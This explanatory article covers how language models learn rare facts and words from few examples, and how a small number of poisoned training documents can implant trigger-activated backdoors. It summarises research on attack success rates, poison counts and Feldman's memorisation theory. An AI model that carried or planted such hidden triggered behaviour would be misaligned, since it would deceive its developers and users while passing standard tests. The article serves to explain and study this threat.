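# Learning from rare examples in large language models, and how a few poisoned documents implant backdoors

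## What are rare examples, poisoned data and backdoors?

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents. Some content in the collection recurs millions of times, but much of it is rare, such as surnames, minor towns, technical terms and events that only a handful of pages describe. Models can learn this rare material from a few examples, which also creates a security risk. Someone who places a small number of documents in the training data can teach the model a behaviour that its developer never intended, and can tie that behaviour to a phrase that ordinary users almost never type. Researchers call planting such documents data poisoning, and they call the hidden behaviour a backdoor.

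### How a language model learns

Training software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, point out that this task draws on a lot of knowledge. For example, to predict the name that follows "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is", a model needs a fact about English literature.

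After each prediction the software looks up the token that really came next and computes a penalty, the loss:

loss = −log p(correct next token)

With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.69 if the model gave the correct token a probability of 50%, 4.6 if it gave 1%, and 13.8 if it gave one in a million. Wrong tokens affect the loss only by taking probability away from the correct one.

The model's behaviour depends on its weights, the millions or billions of adjustable numbers inside the network. The gradient of the loss gives, for each weight, the direction and rate at which a small change would raise the loss. Training moves every weight a little the other way:

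new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

One such adjustment is a gradient step. In practice each step uses a batch of many passages, and the loss is averaged over all the tokens in the batch. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, used batches of half a million to 2 million tokens for versions with up to 13 billion parameters (another word for weights). The models read at most 2,048 tokens at a time, so the larger batches held about a thousand full-length passages. A single odd passage in such a batch therefore supplied about a thousandth of the average that moved the weights. It is not obvious that so small a share should have a lasting effect.

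An exposure is one appearance of a pattern during training. A document that remains in the data in three copies gives three exposures, and a second pass over the same data brings the total to six. The rarest kind of case is the singleton, which has exactly one training example.

In pretraining, the first and longest stage, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge corpus that comes mostly from the web. The resulting model predicts text well but makes a poor assistant, and post-training turns it into a usable one. Jurafsky and Martin divide post-training into instruction tuning and preference alignment. In instruction tuning, the model trains with the same loss on instructions paired with good responses. In preference alignment, people mark one of two continuations as better, and reinforcement learning or a related method makes the better one more likely. Fine-tuning is the general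 term for continuing to train an existing model on a smaller, chosen data set.

For poisoning, the practical difference between pretraining and post-training is who can tamper with the data. Anyone can edit a wiki or publish a web page that may end up in a pretraining corpus. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) observes that such a corpus is too large to verify fully, while companies often check and curate their post-training data by hand.

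### Few training examples and few-shot prompting

The term "few-shot learning" can be confusing because few-shot prompting doesn't change the model's weights. The user puts some worked examples of a task into the prompt, typically 10 to 100 in the GPT-3 experiments, and the model continues the pattern. Jurafsky and Martin note that prompting alters only the context and the activations, the temporary values that the network computes while it processes a text. Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3 the definition of an unfamiliar word once, and the model could then use the word in a sentence, but the next user would have had to supply the definition again.

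Learning from a few training examples changes a model's weights, so it affects everyone who later uses the model. This is how a planted document affects a model, and how a model learns a rare fact that it can recall without a reminder in the prompt.

Brown and colleagues wrote in 2020 that fine-tuning typically takes thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. That is the amount needed for strong performance on a whole task, such as answering questions about arbitrary passages. A model needs far fewer examples to learn one fact, or one behaviour triggered by a particular phrase.

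### The long tail of language

Word frequencies are the easiest way to see how much of language is rare. Under Zipf's law, a word's frequency in a large text is roughly proportional to 1 divided by its rank, where the most common word has rank 1. The second most common word occurs about half as often as the first, and the hundredth about a hundredth as often.

Suppose that a language has 100,000 words and follows the rule exactly. The word of rank r then makes up a share of the text equal to

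1 / (r × H), where H = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100,000 ≈ 12.09

The first thousand terms of that sum add up to about 7.49, so the 1,000 most common words account for 7.49 / 12.09, or 62%, of the text. The other 99,000 words share the remaining 38%, so each is very rare. The word at rank 100,000 appears about once in 1.2 million words. The rarer half of the vocabulary, ranks 50,001 to 100,000, makes up less than 6% of the text.

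Real text has a somewhat thinner tail. Lextutor's *The original idea behind this website* (1998), a page from a vocabulary-learning site, gives a count of 86,741 different words. The most common 1,000 cover 72.0% of an average text, leaving 28% for all the others, and the rarer half of the list covers only about 1%. Nation (2006), in *How Large a Vocabulary Is Needed For Reading and Listening?*, found that the first 1,000 word families cover 77.86% of a million-word corpus of written British English. A word family is a broad unit that includes a base word and its inflections and derivatives, so "nationalistic" counts under "nation". Nation's lists contained 14,000 families and a large number of proper names. The words outside these lists made up 2.65% of the running text but 35% of the distinct word forms. These 15,463 forms occurred 26,821 times in total, an average of fewer than two times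 each.

The 1/rank rule is an approximation that overestimates how often very infrequent words occur. *Zipf's, Heaps' and Taylor's Laws* describes a second, steeper regime among these words, whose frequency falls faster than the square of the rank rises. In *Large-Scale Analysis of Zipf's Law in English Texts*, Moreno-Sánchez, Font-Clos and Corral (2016) fitted three versions of the law to more than 30,000 books, and the most successful version passed a statistical test on just over 40% of them. The 38% in the calculation is therefore best taken as an illustration. Depending on the count used, between a fifth and two fifths of running text lies outside the thousand most common words or word families.

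Researchers call this large stock of individually rare items the long tail. It includes much more than rare words. For example, a sentence about the history of a village bridge may contain only common words, but in a combination that occurs on just one web page. A model that ignored everything that appeared only once or twice in its training data would be much less accurate. According to one body of theory, good prediction on such data requires memorising some of the examples that appear only once.

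### Backdoors and how researchers measure them

A poisoned example is a training example that someone has planted or altered to teach the model something its developer did not intend. The other examples are clean data. Not all poisoning produces a backdoor. According to *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017), most early work on poisoning aimed to make a model perform worse overall, which its owner would soon notice. A backdoor changes the model's behaviour only when a particular feature of the input, called the trigger, is present, so it stays hidden the rest of the time.

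In a harmless hypothetical case, a town library runs a chat assistant that answers questions about opening hours and overdue books in plain prose. Somebody has secretly added exchanges to its training data in which the question mentions a purple umbrella and the answer rhymes. The assistant behaves normally for months, until a visitor asks whether anyone has handed in a purple umbrella and it replies with a rhyming couplet. The mention of a purple umbrella is the trigger, and the switch to verse is the planted behaviour.

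To measure the backdoor, a tester writes 200 questions that mention a purple umbrella. The assistant rhymes in reply to 184 of them, so the attack success rate is 92%. The tester should also ask the same questions of an assistant trained without the poisoned data. If that assistant rhymes in two replies, the baseline is 1%, and nearly all of the 92% comes from the poison.

The library's assistant is then asked 500 questions without the umbrella, and it answers 495 of them in ordinary prose. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) would call this a clean accuracy of 99%, because it defines the term as how often the planted behaviour stays away when the trigger is absent. In work on classifiers, clean accuracy more often means the share of ordinary inputs that the model gets right. An assistant that answered in ordinary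 prose but gave the wrong opening hours would do well by the first definition and badly by the second. The paper adds a third measure, near-trigger accuracy, which uses inputs that resemble the trigger. Questions about a green umbrella, for example, would test whether the assistant responds to the intended phrase or to umbrellas in general.

Some behaviours can be counted only after researchers choose a cut-off. Zhang and colleagues trained models to produce gibberish in response to a trigger, and counted a response as gibberish if its perplexity under a separate model exceeded 100. Perplexity is, loosely, the inverse of the probability that the separate model gives to the average token, so a perplexity above 100 means an average probability below 1%. Success rates from different papers are comparable only to the extent that the papers measure success in the same way.

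A high attack success rate combined with high clean accuracy is troublesome because a developer who relied on standard test questions, which do not mention purple umbrellas, would see nothing wrong.

### Poison count and poison rate

The poison count measures the size of an attack as the number of poisoned examples, and the poison rate measures it as their share of the training data. If the count stays at 250 documents, the rate falls as the corpus grows.

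| | Corpus of 10 million documents | Corpus of 1 billion documents |
|---|---|---|
| Poison rate of 250 documents | 0.0025% (1 in 40,000) | 0.000025% (1 in 4 million) |
| Documents needed for a rate of 0.0025% | 250 | 25,000 |
| Documents needed for a rate of 0.1% | 10,000 | 1 million |

A larger training corpus protects the developer if backdoor formation depends on the proportion of poisoned documents, because an attacker facing a corpus a hundred times larger has to place a hundred times as many. If it depends on the number of poisoned documents instead, a larger corpus gives no such protection and may even help the attacker, since it draws on more sources that an outsider can tamper with.

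Poisoned documents also appear less often during training when the corpus is larger. With 1,000 documents to a batch, one pass over the smaller corpus takes 10,000 gradient steps, and about one step in 40 includes a poisoned document. In the larger corpus, it is about one step in 4,000. Intuitively, the clean training in between should erase what the model learned from the poisoned documents, so their proportion in the corpus seems like the natural measure.

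A poisoning rate also depends on whether it is computed over documents or tokens. A poisoned document twice as long as the average counts double in a rate computed over tokens, so a percentage is hard to interpret without its unit.

### From image classifiers to language models

Backdoor research on modern neural networks began with image models. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) considered a customer who pays an outside firm to train a model and receives one with a hidden flaw. They trained a classifier of handwritten digits on a mixture of normal images and images that carried a small mark and a false label. The network gave more than 99% of marked test images the wrong label the attacker intended. Its average error on clean images was 0.48%, compared with 0.50% for a network trained without the marked images. In a second experiment, a traffic-sign detector classified more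 than 90% of stop signs bearing a small sticker as speed-limit signs. Gu and colleagues measured the amount of poisoned data as a proportion of the training set, and reported that the digit attack still worked when marked images made up only 10% of it.

Ten percent is a lot of data, and their attacker controlled the whole training process. A few months later, Chen and colleagues studied a weaker attacker, who knew neither the face-recognition model nor its training data and could only add images. About 50 poisoned images among some 600,000 (0.008%) gave an attack success rate above 90%, and 5 were enough in a narrower version of the attack that used a single image as the key. Chen and colleagues contrast this with earlier work, which commonly assumed that the attacker could poison a substantial share of the training set, such as 20%. Evidence that very small doses can suffice therefore dates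 from near the start of the field.

Later work attacked text models. Chan, Tay and colleagues (2020), in *Poison Attacks against Text Datasets with Conditional Adversarially Regularized Autoencoder*, reported success rates above 80% against a text classifier with 1% poisoned data. Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, added up to 50 poisoned examples to the 67,439 in a film-review data set, so that a classifier would label negative sentences as positive if they contained a chosen phrase. With 50 examples that contained the phrase, the attack succeeded every time for all three phrases tested. With 50 concealed examples, which never mentioned the phrase, it still succeeded 49% of the time for one of the phrases. Ordinary accuracy fell from 94.8% to no lower than 94.7%. Steering a model that writes text was harder than changing a classifier's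 label. With 150 concealed examples in a dialogue data set of about 50,000 comments, nearly 20% of the generated samples had the intended negative tone.

Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, applied the method to models that follow instructions. They found that as few as 100 poisoned examples could change how a model treated a chosen phrase, even on kinds of task that contained no poison in training. With 100 poisoned examples, a model with 3 billion parameters made the intended error more than twice as often as one with 770 million. But the fine-tuning data for these tests came to only about 5,000 examples, so the poison rate was fairly high, at about 2%, and training ran through the data ten times, so the model saw poisoned examples 1,000 times.

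In a data set of fixed size, the number of poisoned examples determines their percentage, which is probably why quoting percentages caused so little trouble. Pretraining researchers kept doing it. Zhang and colleagues let their attacker poison 0.1% of the training data in most of their experiments, which means a billion tokens for every trillion in the corpus. They trained models of several sizes on the same 100 billion tokens, so a given percentage always meant the same amount of poison, and comparing model sizes could not show whether the percentage or the amount mattered. Souly and colleagues varied the amount of clean data while holding the number of poisoned documents fixed, and found that 250 documents were enough to implant a backdoor at every model size they trained.

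## How few examples does a language model need to learn a rare fact or word?

A single occurrence can be enough for a model to do better than chance with an unfamiliar word. Facts take more. In the models for which researchers have counted occurrences, a fact had to appear a hundred times or more before the model could answer even half of the questions about such facts correctly. The number depends on the model's size, the rest of its training data and how the tester asks. All the evidence below is about learning facts and words, not backdoors.

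### Early evidence from question answering

In 2020 Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues reported in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that larger models are more sample-efficient, meaning they reach a given loss after training on fewer tokens. But they averaged the loss over all text, and common words make up most of that average, so a model could lower it substantially while learning few additional rare facts.

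Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, took trivia questions, such as which city Dante was born in, and counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject and the answer (here, Dante and Florence). BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when 10 documents mentioned both, and more than 55% when 10,000 did. People who had the relevant passage in front of them did best on the questions about rare facts, so those questions weren't harder in themselves.

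The counts are rough. When Kandpal and colleagues checked 300 matching documents by hand, only 33% contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained something relevant. So of ten matching documents, perhaps three or four stated the fact.

To test whether the documents caused the higher accuracy, the researchers deleted the matching documents for a sample of questions and retrained a 4.8-billion-parameter model. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many matching documents. Both versions of the model did badly on the rarest facts, so the deletion made little difference there. The experiment is good evidence that documents matter for common facts, but it doesn't show how much one document contributes to learning a rare fact.

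Larger models also did better on rare facts, but accuracy improved slowly with size. On questions with fewer than 100 matching documents, BLOOM's accuracy rose linearly with the logarithm of its parameter count. If that trend continued, a model would need 10^18 parameters to match human accuracy, millions of times as many as BLOOM-176B has. The paper's introduction instead gives 10^15, which is thousands of times as many.

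### Eight models and one set of facts

In *From Data to Knowledge*, Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025) trained eight models on the same five billion tokens of Wikipedia, which makes the models easier to compare. They used four architectures in two sizes each: GPT-2 and Llama, which are transformers like most current language models, and two alternatives, xLSTM and Mamba2. They then counted how many sentences in the corpus mentioned both halves of a fact, such as an aircraft and its manufacturer.

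To test a model, Christoph and colleagues turned each fact into a set of sentences that differ only in the answer, such as "The capital of Uganda is …" completed with different cities. The model is right if it gives the true sentence the highest probability. They sorted the facts into frequency bins and also divided them into two groups at 1,024 occurrences.

| Model | Parameters | Accuracy, facts seen under 1,024 times | Accuracy, facts seen 1,024 times or more |
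|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, small | 209 million | 26.2% | 83.4% |
| GPT-2, medium | 355 million | 28.6% | 87.5% |
| Llama, small | 208 million | 29.1% | 88.7% |
| Llama, medium | 360 million | 32.7% | 85.4% |
| xLSTM, small | 247 million | 26.4% | 79.4% |
| xLSTM, medium | 406 million | 29.0% | 82.2% |
| Mamba2, small | 172 million | 26.8% | 82.2% |
| Mamba2, medium | 432 million | 30.5% | 81.4% |

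The paper concludes that the models perform similarly on frequent facts and differ notably on infrequent ones. The table supports this in relative terms, since the best model got 25% more of the rarer facts right than the worst did, compared with 12% more of the frequent ones. In percentage points, however, the gap between the best and worst model is smaller for the rarer facts (6.5 points) than for the frequent ones (9.3 points). Size also has a more consistent effect on the rarer facts, where the medium model beat the small one in all four architectures. On frequent facts, the small Llama and the small Mamba2 beat their larger versions.

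"Under 1,024" is a very broad group, and it includes facts that occurred a handful of times. For a finer picture, Christoph and colleagues fitted a curve to the results:

probability of a correct answer = 1 − 0.88 / (1 + x)^α

Here x is the number of occurrences, and a higher α means the model gains more from each one. The value of α ranged from 0.084 for the small GPT-2 to 0.120 for the medium Llama. By this formula, the medium Llama has a 12% chance of being right about a fact with no matching sentence, 19% after one occurrence, 34% after 10 and 49% after 100. It needs about 110 occurrences to reach 50%, and the small GPT-2 needs about 840.

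Those figures are uncertain. The curve gives the medium Llama 62% accuracy at 1,000 occurrences, while its measured accuracy above 1,024 occurrences was 85%. The count also misses any fact spread over two sentences, and all eight models are tiny by current standards.

### The same word in a larger corpus

*LongTail-Swap* tests rare words rather than facts. Algayres, Saint-James and colleagues (2025) applied it to 16 models from the BabyLM challenge, a competition to train language models on roughly as much text as a person might encounter while growing up. The models came from eight architectures, each trained once on 10 million words and once on 100 million.

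The part of the test on meaning starts with two sentences, each containing a word about as rare as the other's, say one about a cat sleeping on a mat and one about a boat sailing on the sea. Swapping the two words makes both sentences wrong. A model passes if it assigns the original sentences a higher probability than the swapped ones, and guessing gives 50%. Other parts of the test cover word endings and grammatical agreement.

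Accuracy on meaning was 32 points lower for words that occurred once than for the most frequent words in the smaller corpus, and 29 points lower in the larger one. The models still did better than chance on words that occurred once.

On average, models trained on 100 million words did better on rare words than models trained on 10 million, even when the words appeared the same number of times in both corpora. A word that occurs once makes up a tenth as large a share of the bigger corpus. If the surrounding text diluted the effect of a rare example, as the intuition behind poison rates suggests, the models trained on the bigger corpus should have learned the word less well.

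Algayres and colleagues suggest that a larger corpus makes a model better at using context. This is plausible, because a model that has learned "telescope" and "chemical" well can learn more from one sentence about spectrography than a model that has barely learned those words. More ordinary text can therefore make a rare example more informative, even as it makes that example a smaller share of the data.

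Most of these models, however, split rare words into pieces, so they may partly infer a word's meaning from familiar pieces instead of learning it from the one occurrence. Algayres and colleagues also trained models that treat each word as a single token. On the meaning test, the one trained on 100 million words scored at chance for words seen once, but the one trained on 10 million did not. They attribute this to limited capacity, since the model stayed the same size while the corpus grew.

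A model may also train on a word several times even if the word occurs only once in the corpus. In the experiments on single-word tokens, the opening phase of training alone covered 125 million tokens, so the model went through the smaller corpus several times. The comparison also uses different words at the same count, because the words that occur once in 100 million differ from those that occur once in 10 million.

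In a larger experiment, reported in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) inserted passages about invented entities into the training of OLMo, an open language model. They resumed training from versions that had already seen about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens. The immediate gain from each insertion was no larger in the versions that had trained on more text, but it was larger in a model with 7 billion parameters than in one with 1 billion.

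The two results may be compatible. Even the earliest of those versions had seen over a thousand times as much text as the larger BabyLM corpus, so it may already have had most of the background knowledge that helps with an unfamiliar passage. The measures also differ, because Chang and colleagues recorded the gain shortly after each insertion, whereas *LongTail-Swap* tests the finished model.

### When a model learns rare tokens

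Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, followed individual tokens through training. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens and repeatedly measured its loss on each token of a fixed set of held-out text. The average loss fell smoothly, but the loss on a single token typically stayed level for a while, dropped over a fairly short stretch of training, and levelled off again. They described each drop with an S-shaped curve:

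loss at step a = final loss + Δ × [1 − σ(λ(a − τ))], where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The size of the drop is Δ, and λ sets how abrupt it is. The learning time, τ, is the step at which half of the drop has happened. The median drop across the validation tokens was 0.815, which multiplies the probability of the correct token by about 2.3, though that probability is often still far below 1.

The model learned rarer tokens later, with some small fluctuations along the way. It was also later to learn tokens that it could predict well only with a long stretch of preceding text.

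A model could learn a rare token later than a common one even if both need the same number of exposures. If every token needs 1,000 exposures, one that occurs once per million tokens reaches that number after a billion tokens of training, and one that occurs once per hundred million reaches it after 100 billion. Wang and colleagues measured when the drop happened but didn't count how many times each token had appeared in training by then.

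They also trained 60 models, from roughly 400 million to 6 billion parameters, on 10 billion tokens each. The loss on individual tokens again dropped in steps, this time as the models got larger. Larger models learned to predict tokens that smaller models had not learned from the same amount of text. This agrees with the earlier claim that larger models are more sample-efficient, and shows the gain on individual tokens.

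### Reciting a text, recalling a fact and using it

Whether a model has "learned" a fact depends on what the model must do with that fact. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) invented a metal called Zorvathine that melts when cooled below −10 °C. A model recites this fact if it can complete the sentence stating it, and recalls it if it can answer a differently worded question about what happens to Zorvathine in the cold. It uses the fact if it can work out, for example, that a Zorvathine flask would melt if filled with liquid nitrogen.

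A language model usually has to see a long text repeatedly before it can recite it exactly. *Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (2025), a position paper that draws on earlier experiments, argues that text seen fewer than four times poses little risk of word-for-word reproduction. This threshold is a judgement about privacy and copyright risk, not a minimum for learning.

In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) mixed test questions and their correct answers into the training data of a model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on 210 billion tokens. Four repetitions gave the model an advantage of about one percentage point on those questions, and 144 repetitions gave it 19 points. In another experiment, the same model completed 74.4% of the sequences word for word although it had never seen those exact sequences, so exact recitation does not prove that a text was in the training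 data.

Even one exposure has a measurable effect on all three abilities. When Chang and colleagues inserted a passage into the training data, the probability of the right words rose most for a sentence copied from the passage, less for a paraphrase, and least for a conclusion that combined several sentences. When they inserted ten paraphrases of the passage instead of ten identical copies, the gap between the copied sentence and its paraphrase almost disappeared. Much of the gain faded afterwards. They measured probabilities, and their results don't show how many exposures a model needs before it answers correctly.

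Bordt and Pawelczyk let software choose how many texts about some invented facts to include in a model's training data. Every 1,000 steps, the software checked the probability the model assigned to the facts and adjusted how often the texts appeared in the data that followed. By the end, the texts had taken up 26 million tokens, about 0.012% of the training data, and the model answered 25% of questions about the facts correctly.

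A model's ability to use a fact depends at least as much on the variety of the examples as on their number. O'Neill and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on invented facts. One method repeated the same statement in two formats. The other used 24 varied examples of each fact, including rewordings, questions with answers, and consequences. Graders gave each answer a lenient mark, which required only that the answer contain the fact, and a strict mark, which required it to answer the question.

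After repetition, lenient scores were 26 to 28 percentage points higher than strict ones, which means the models often stated the fact but failed to apply it. With varied examples, the gap was 3 to 4 points. Extending the repetition to 192 training steps kept recall high but did not consistently improve how well the models used the fact.

The varied examples may have revealed some of the conclusions the test asked for, so O'Neill and colleagues also tried 24 varied prompts that only asked the model to recall or reword the fact. The gap still shrank, from 27.4 to 5.4 points, so most of the benefit didn't depend on worked applications. But the model saw these 24 examples in a short, concentrated course of fine-tuning. In pretraining, billions of tokens of other text may separate two mentions of a fact, and the number needed could be quite different.

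Word-for-word recall is therefore a poor measure of usable knowledge. *FictionalQA* (2025), a data set of invented events built to study both together, also indicates that the conditions that favour exact memorisation may differ from those that favour learning the fact.

### Where models still fail on rare facts

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) found that missing facts are no longer the main problem for leading models, at least on Wikipedia. Researchers usually attribute the low scores of 2022 to rare facts missing from the models. The study tested 13 models on 2,150 facts and separated storage from recall. A fact counted as stored if the model could supply it when given the text that comes just before it on the Wikipedia page. It counted as known if the model could answer four questions about it, with two phrasings in each direction (where a band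 first played, and which band first played there).

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts. They failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them when they answered without reasoning first, and 11–12% when they reasoned first.

Rare facts lagged behind popular ones more in recall than in storage. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-viewed fifth of pages and 99.5% of those from the most-viewed fifth, a gap of 5 points. Among the stored facts, it could directly recall 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones, a gap of 21 points. Reasoning helped more with the rare facts, adding 20.1 points compared with 11.3 for the popular ones.

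The overall difference between storage and recall comes partly from the definitions. A fact counted as stored if the model succeeded on at least one of two tasks, but as recalled only if it succeeded on all four questions. The comparison between rare and popular facts is fairer because the same rules applied to both. Calderon and colleagues measured rarity by page views, which is a bigger limitation. A page with few visitors may still have many copies in the training data, so the results don't show that these models learn from fewer exposures.

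These results make the old extrapolation to 10^15 or 10^18 parameters look like a poor guide. It extended a trend within one family of models, and later developers changed the data and training methods as well as the size. Missing knowledge is still a large part of the problem for small models. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts the model had not stored fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion.

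Models also tend to do better on facts from Wikipedia than on knowledge from some other areas. The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes persistent failures on local statutes, the procedural rules of lower courts, and languages with little online text, such as Amharic and Sepedi. In these areas, models often give a fluent wrong answer instead of expressing doubt.

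Putting the missing information in the prompt often helps. Kandpal and colleagues found that a relevant paragraph raised accuracy most on rare facts. In *LongTail-Swap*, adding a single training sentence containing the rare word to the prompt raised scores on the meaning test by about 5 points for the rarest words, so the models had evidently not learned all they could from that sentence during training. But this is not always enough. In one medical test that Badhe and colleagues cite, open-source models missed about 60% of rare diseases even when the prompt described the relevant signs.

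## Why does good generalisation require learning from single examples?

A model that ignores one-off examples loses accuracy on long-tailed data, but a model that learns from them also learns some errors, because it is rarely possible to tell from one example whether it reflects a real but rare pattern or a mistake. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, formalised this argument as a theorem about classifiers, which assign each input one of a fixed set of labels. The result needs some adjustment to apply to language models.

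### A definition of memorisation

Modern classifiers often get 95–100% of their training examples right but only 50–80% of new ones. To do this, they must fit mislabelled examples and oddities whose labels can't be inferred from the rest of the data. Statisticians traditionally regarded this as a fault and penalised complicated models to prevent it. Feldman argued that on long-tailed data, the most accurate models have to fit such examples.

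The argument needs a measure of how much a model's answer on a training example depends on having trained on that example:

mem(A, S, i) = Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ when A trains on S] − Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ when A trains on S without example i]

Here A is the training algorithm, S is the training set, and example i consists of an input xᵢ and its label yᵢ. The trained model is h, so h(xᵢ) = yᵢ means the model gives the example its recorded label. Pr is the probability over the randomness in training, such as the random choice of starting weights.

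Suppose that 95 of 100 models trained with an odd photograph of a bee label it "bee", but only 15 of 100 models trained without it do. The photograph's memorisation score is 0.95 − 0.15 = 0.80. An ordinary photograph of a bee might score 0.01, because models can learn to label it correctly from the other bee photographs. Feldman suggests counting an example as memorised if it scores above some fixed level, such as 0.5. The average score over a training set is, in expectation, the gap between accuracy on the training data and accuracy on new data. If a model gets 100% of training examples and 80% of new ones right, the average score is about 0.2.

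An example can have a low score and still affect the model. If the training set contains two copies of the odd photograph, removing one hardly matters, so both score close to zero. The same should be true of 250 poisoned documents that all teach one behaviour. Each would have a low score, although together they change the model.

### The cost of ignoring singletons

Feldman treats the data as a mixture of N subpopulations, such as photographs of one species of bird from one angle. All members of a subpopulation have the same label. Some subpopulations are common and many are rare, but the training algorithm has no advance information about which are which. It cannot reliably predict the labels of many subpopulations until a member of each appears in the training data.

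Let α be a subpopulation's frequency, meaning its share of all inputs. In a training set of n examples, the chance that it appears exactly once is nα(1 − α)^(n−1), since one example must come from it and the other n − 1 must not. Weighting each possible frequency by this chance gives the expected frequency of a subpopulation that has appeared exactly once:

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)^(n−1)] / E[α(1 − α)^(n−1)]

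The E stands for an average over the possible frequencies. In its simplest form, the theorem is then

err(A) ≥ opt + τ₁ × E[errn(A, 1)]

The left side, err(A), is the expected error on new inputs. The term opt is the lowest error any algorithm could achieve with the same amount of data, and it is above zero because some subpopulations never appear in training. In the last term, errn(A, 1) is the number of singletons the trained model gets wrong, and E averages over training sets. Each singleton the model gets wrong therefore adds τ₁ to the error. The full theorem has similar terms for subpopulations that appear twice, three times and so on.

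The formula holds because a model that gets a singleton wrong will also get the rest of its subpopulation wrong, and that subpopulation supplies, on average, a share τ₁ of future inputs. In the basic version, all members of a subpopulation are identical, so the mistake carries over. When the members differ, Feldman multiplies τ₁ by a number between 0 and 1 that measures how closely the model's prediction on the training example matches its predictions on the other members. If a network stored each odd example as an isolated exception, this number could be close to zero, and the theorem would give no reason to fit singletons.

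Feldman gives an example with 50,000 training examples and 50,000 subpopulations whose frequencies follow Zipf's law. About 17% of the training examples are singletons, and τ₁ is about 0.47/n, or roughly one in 100,000. The singletons' subpopulations together make up about 0.17 × 0.47, or 8%, of future inputs. With ten equally common labels, a model that guesses on these inputs is wrong nine times in ten, which adds about 7 percentage points to an unavoidable error of about 15%. With two labels, guessing adds about 4 points to an unavoidable error of about 8.5%.

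Ignoring singletons adds substantial error only if many subpopulations have a frequency near 1/n, so that each typically appears once in a training set of n examples. If every subpopulation were either common or vanishingly rare, ignoring all the singletons would add almost no error, however many there were.

### An example with 1,000 singletons

Suppose a classifier with ten labels trains on 10,000 examples, of which 1,000 are singletons. Of the singletons, 400 come from real subpopulations that each make up one in 10,000 inputs. The other 600 are noise, such as garbled records with meaningless labels, and each belongs to a type that makes up one in 10 million inputs.

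| | From recurring groups | Noise | All singletons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |
| Share of future inputs for each | 0.01% | 0.00001% | 0.004% on average |
| Share of future inputs in total | 4% | 0.006% | 4.006% |
| Error added by guessing (wrong 90% of the time) | 3.6 points | 0.005 points | 3.6 points |

The average in the last column is τ₁, here about 0.4/n. Ignoring all 1,000 singletons lowers accuracy on new data by 3.6 percentage points, nearly all of it from the 400 useful ones. Fitting the 600 noisy ones lowers accuracy by at most a few thousandths of a point, because inputs like them almost never come up again. The best policy is therefore to fit everything, even if the developer knows that most singletons are noisy but can't tell which.

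The recurring groups may also contain wrong labels. If random labels replaced 20% of the correct ones, fitting the 400 would still reduce error by 2.9 points compared with guessing. In general, Feldman shows that fitting a singleton helps as long as its recorded label is more likely to be right than any other, though the benefit shrinks as the margin narrows. But memorising a mislabelled example from a common subpopulation, where plenty of other examples have the right label, can do harm.

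### Why a planted example can pass for a useful one

The 400 useful singletons and the 600 noisy ones each appear exactly once, so they can't be told apart by count. *SoK*, a survey of research on memorisation (Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis, 2023), describes mislabelled examples and useful examples of rare groups as statistically indistinguishable at training time. A training method that fits the useful examples will also fit the mislabelled ones.

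Learning from single examples also helps an attacker. If someone adds one record that pairs an unusual input with a chosen label, that record looks like the only known member of a rare group. Fitting it barely affects accuracy on ordinary inputs, for the same reason that fitting noise does little harm, so the developer's usual tests won't reveal it. A few hundred planted documents that agree with one another look even more like a genuine rare topic, because repetition is normally good evidence that a pattern will recur.

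The theorem assumes that the training examples are a random sample of the inputs the model will receive later, so applying it to poisoning is an inference. The one connection Feldman draws is that a training method is more robust to poisoning if its predictions hardly change when any single example changes. Such a method can memorise only a limited amount, which makes it less accurate on long-tailed data.

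The examples may also differ in more than their number. In *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) object that current theory lumps together rare classes, unusual but valid examples, and noise. They cite a proposal for telling valid rare examples from outliers: the valid ones are more robust to small adversarial changes to the input, and separately trained models agree more about them. Such checks might catch accidental errors, but they seem less promising against deliberate poison, since every model trained on a consistent planted pattern may learn it and therefore agree.

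### Tests on images

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory on three collections of labelled images: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-100 (small pictures in 100 classes) and ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes). They trained 2,000 networks on random selections of 70% of ImageNet, and did the same with 4,000 networks each for MNIST and CIFAR-100. For any image, they could then compare the networks that had trained on it with those that had not. This avoided removing one example at a time, which would have required millions of training runs.

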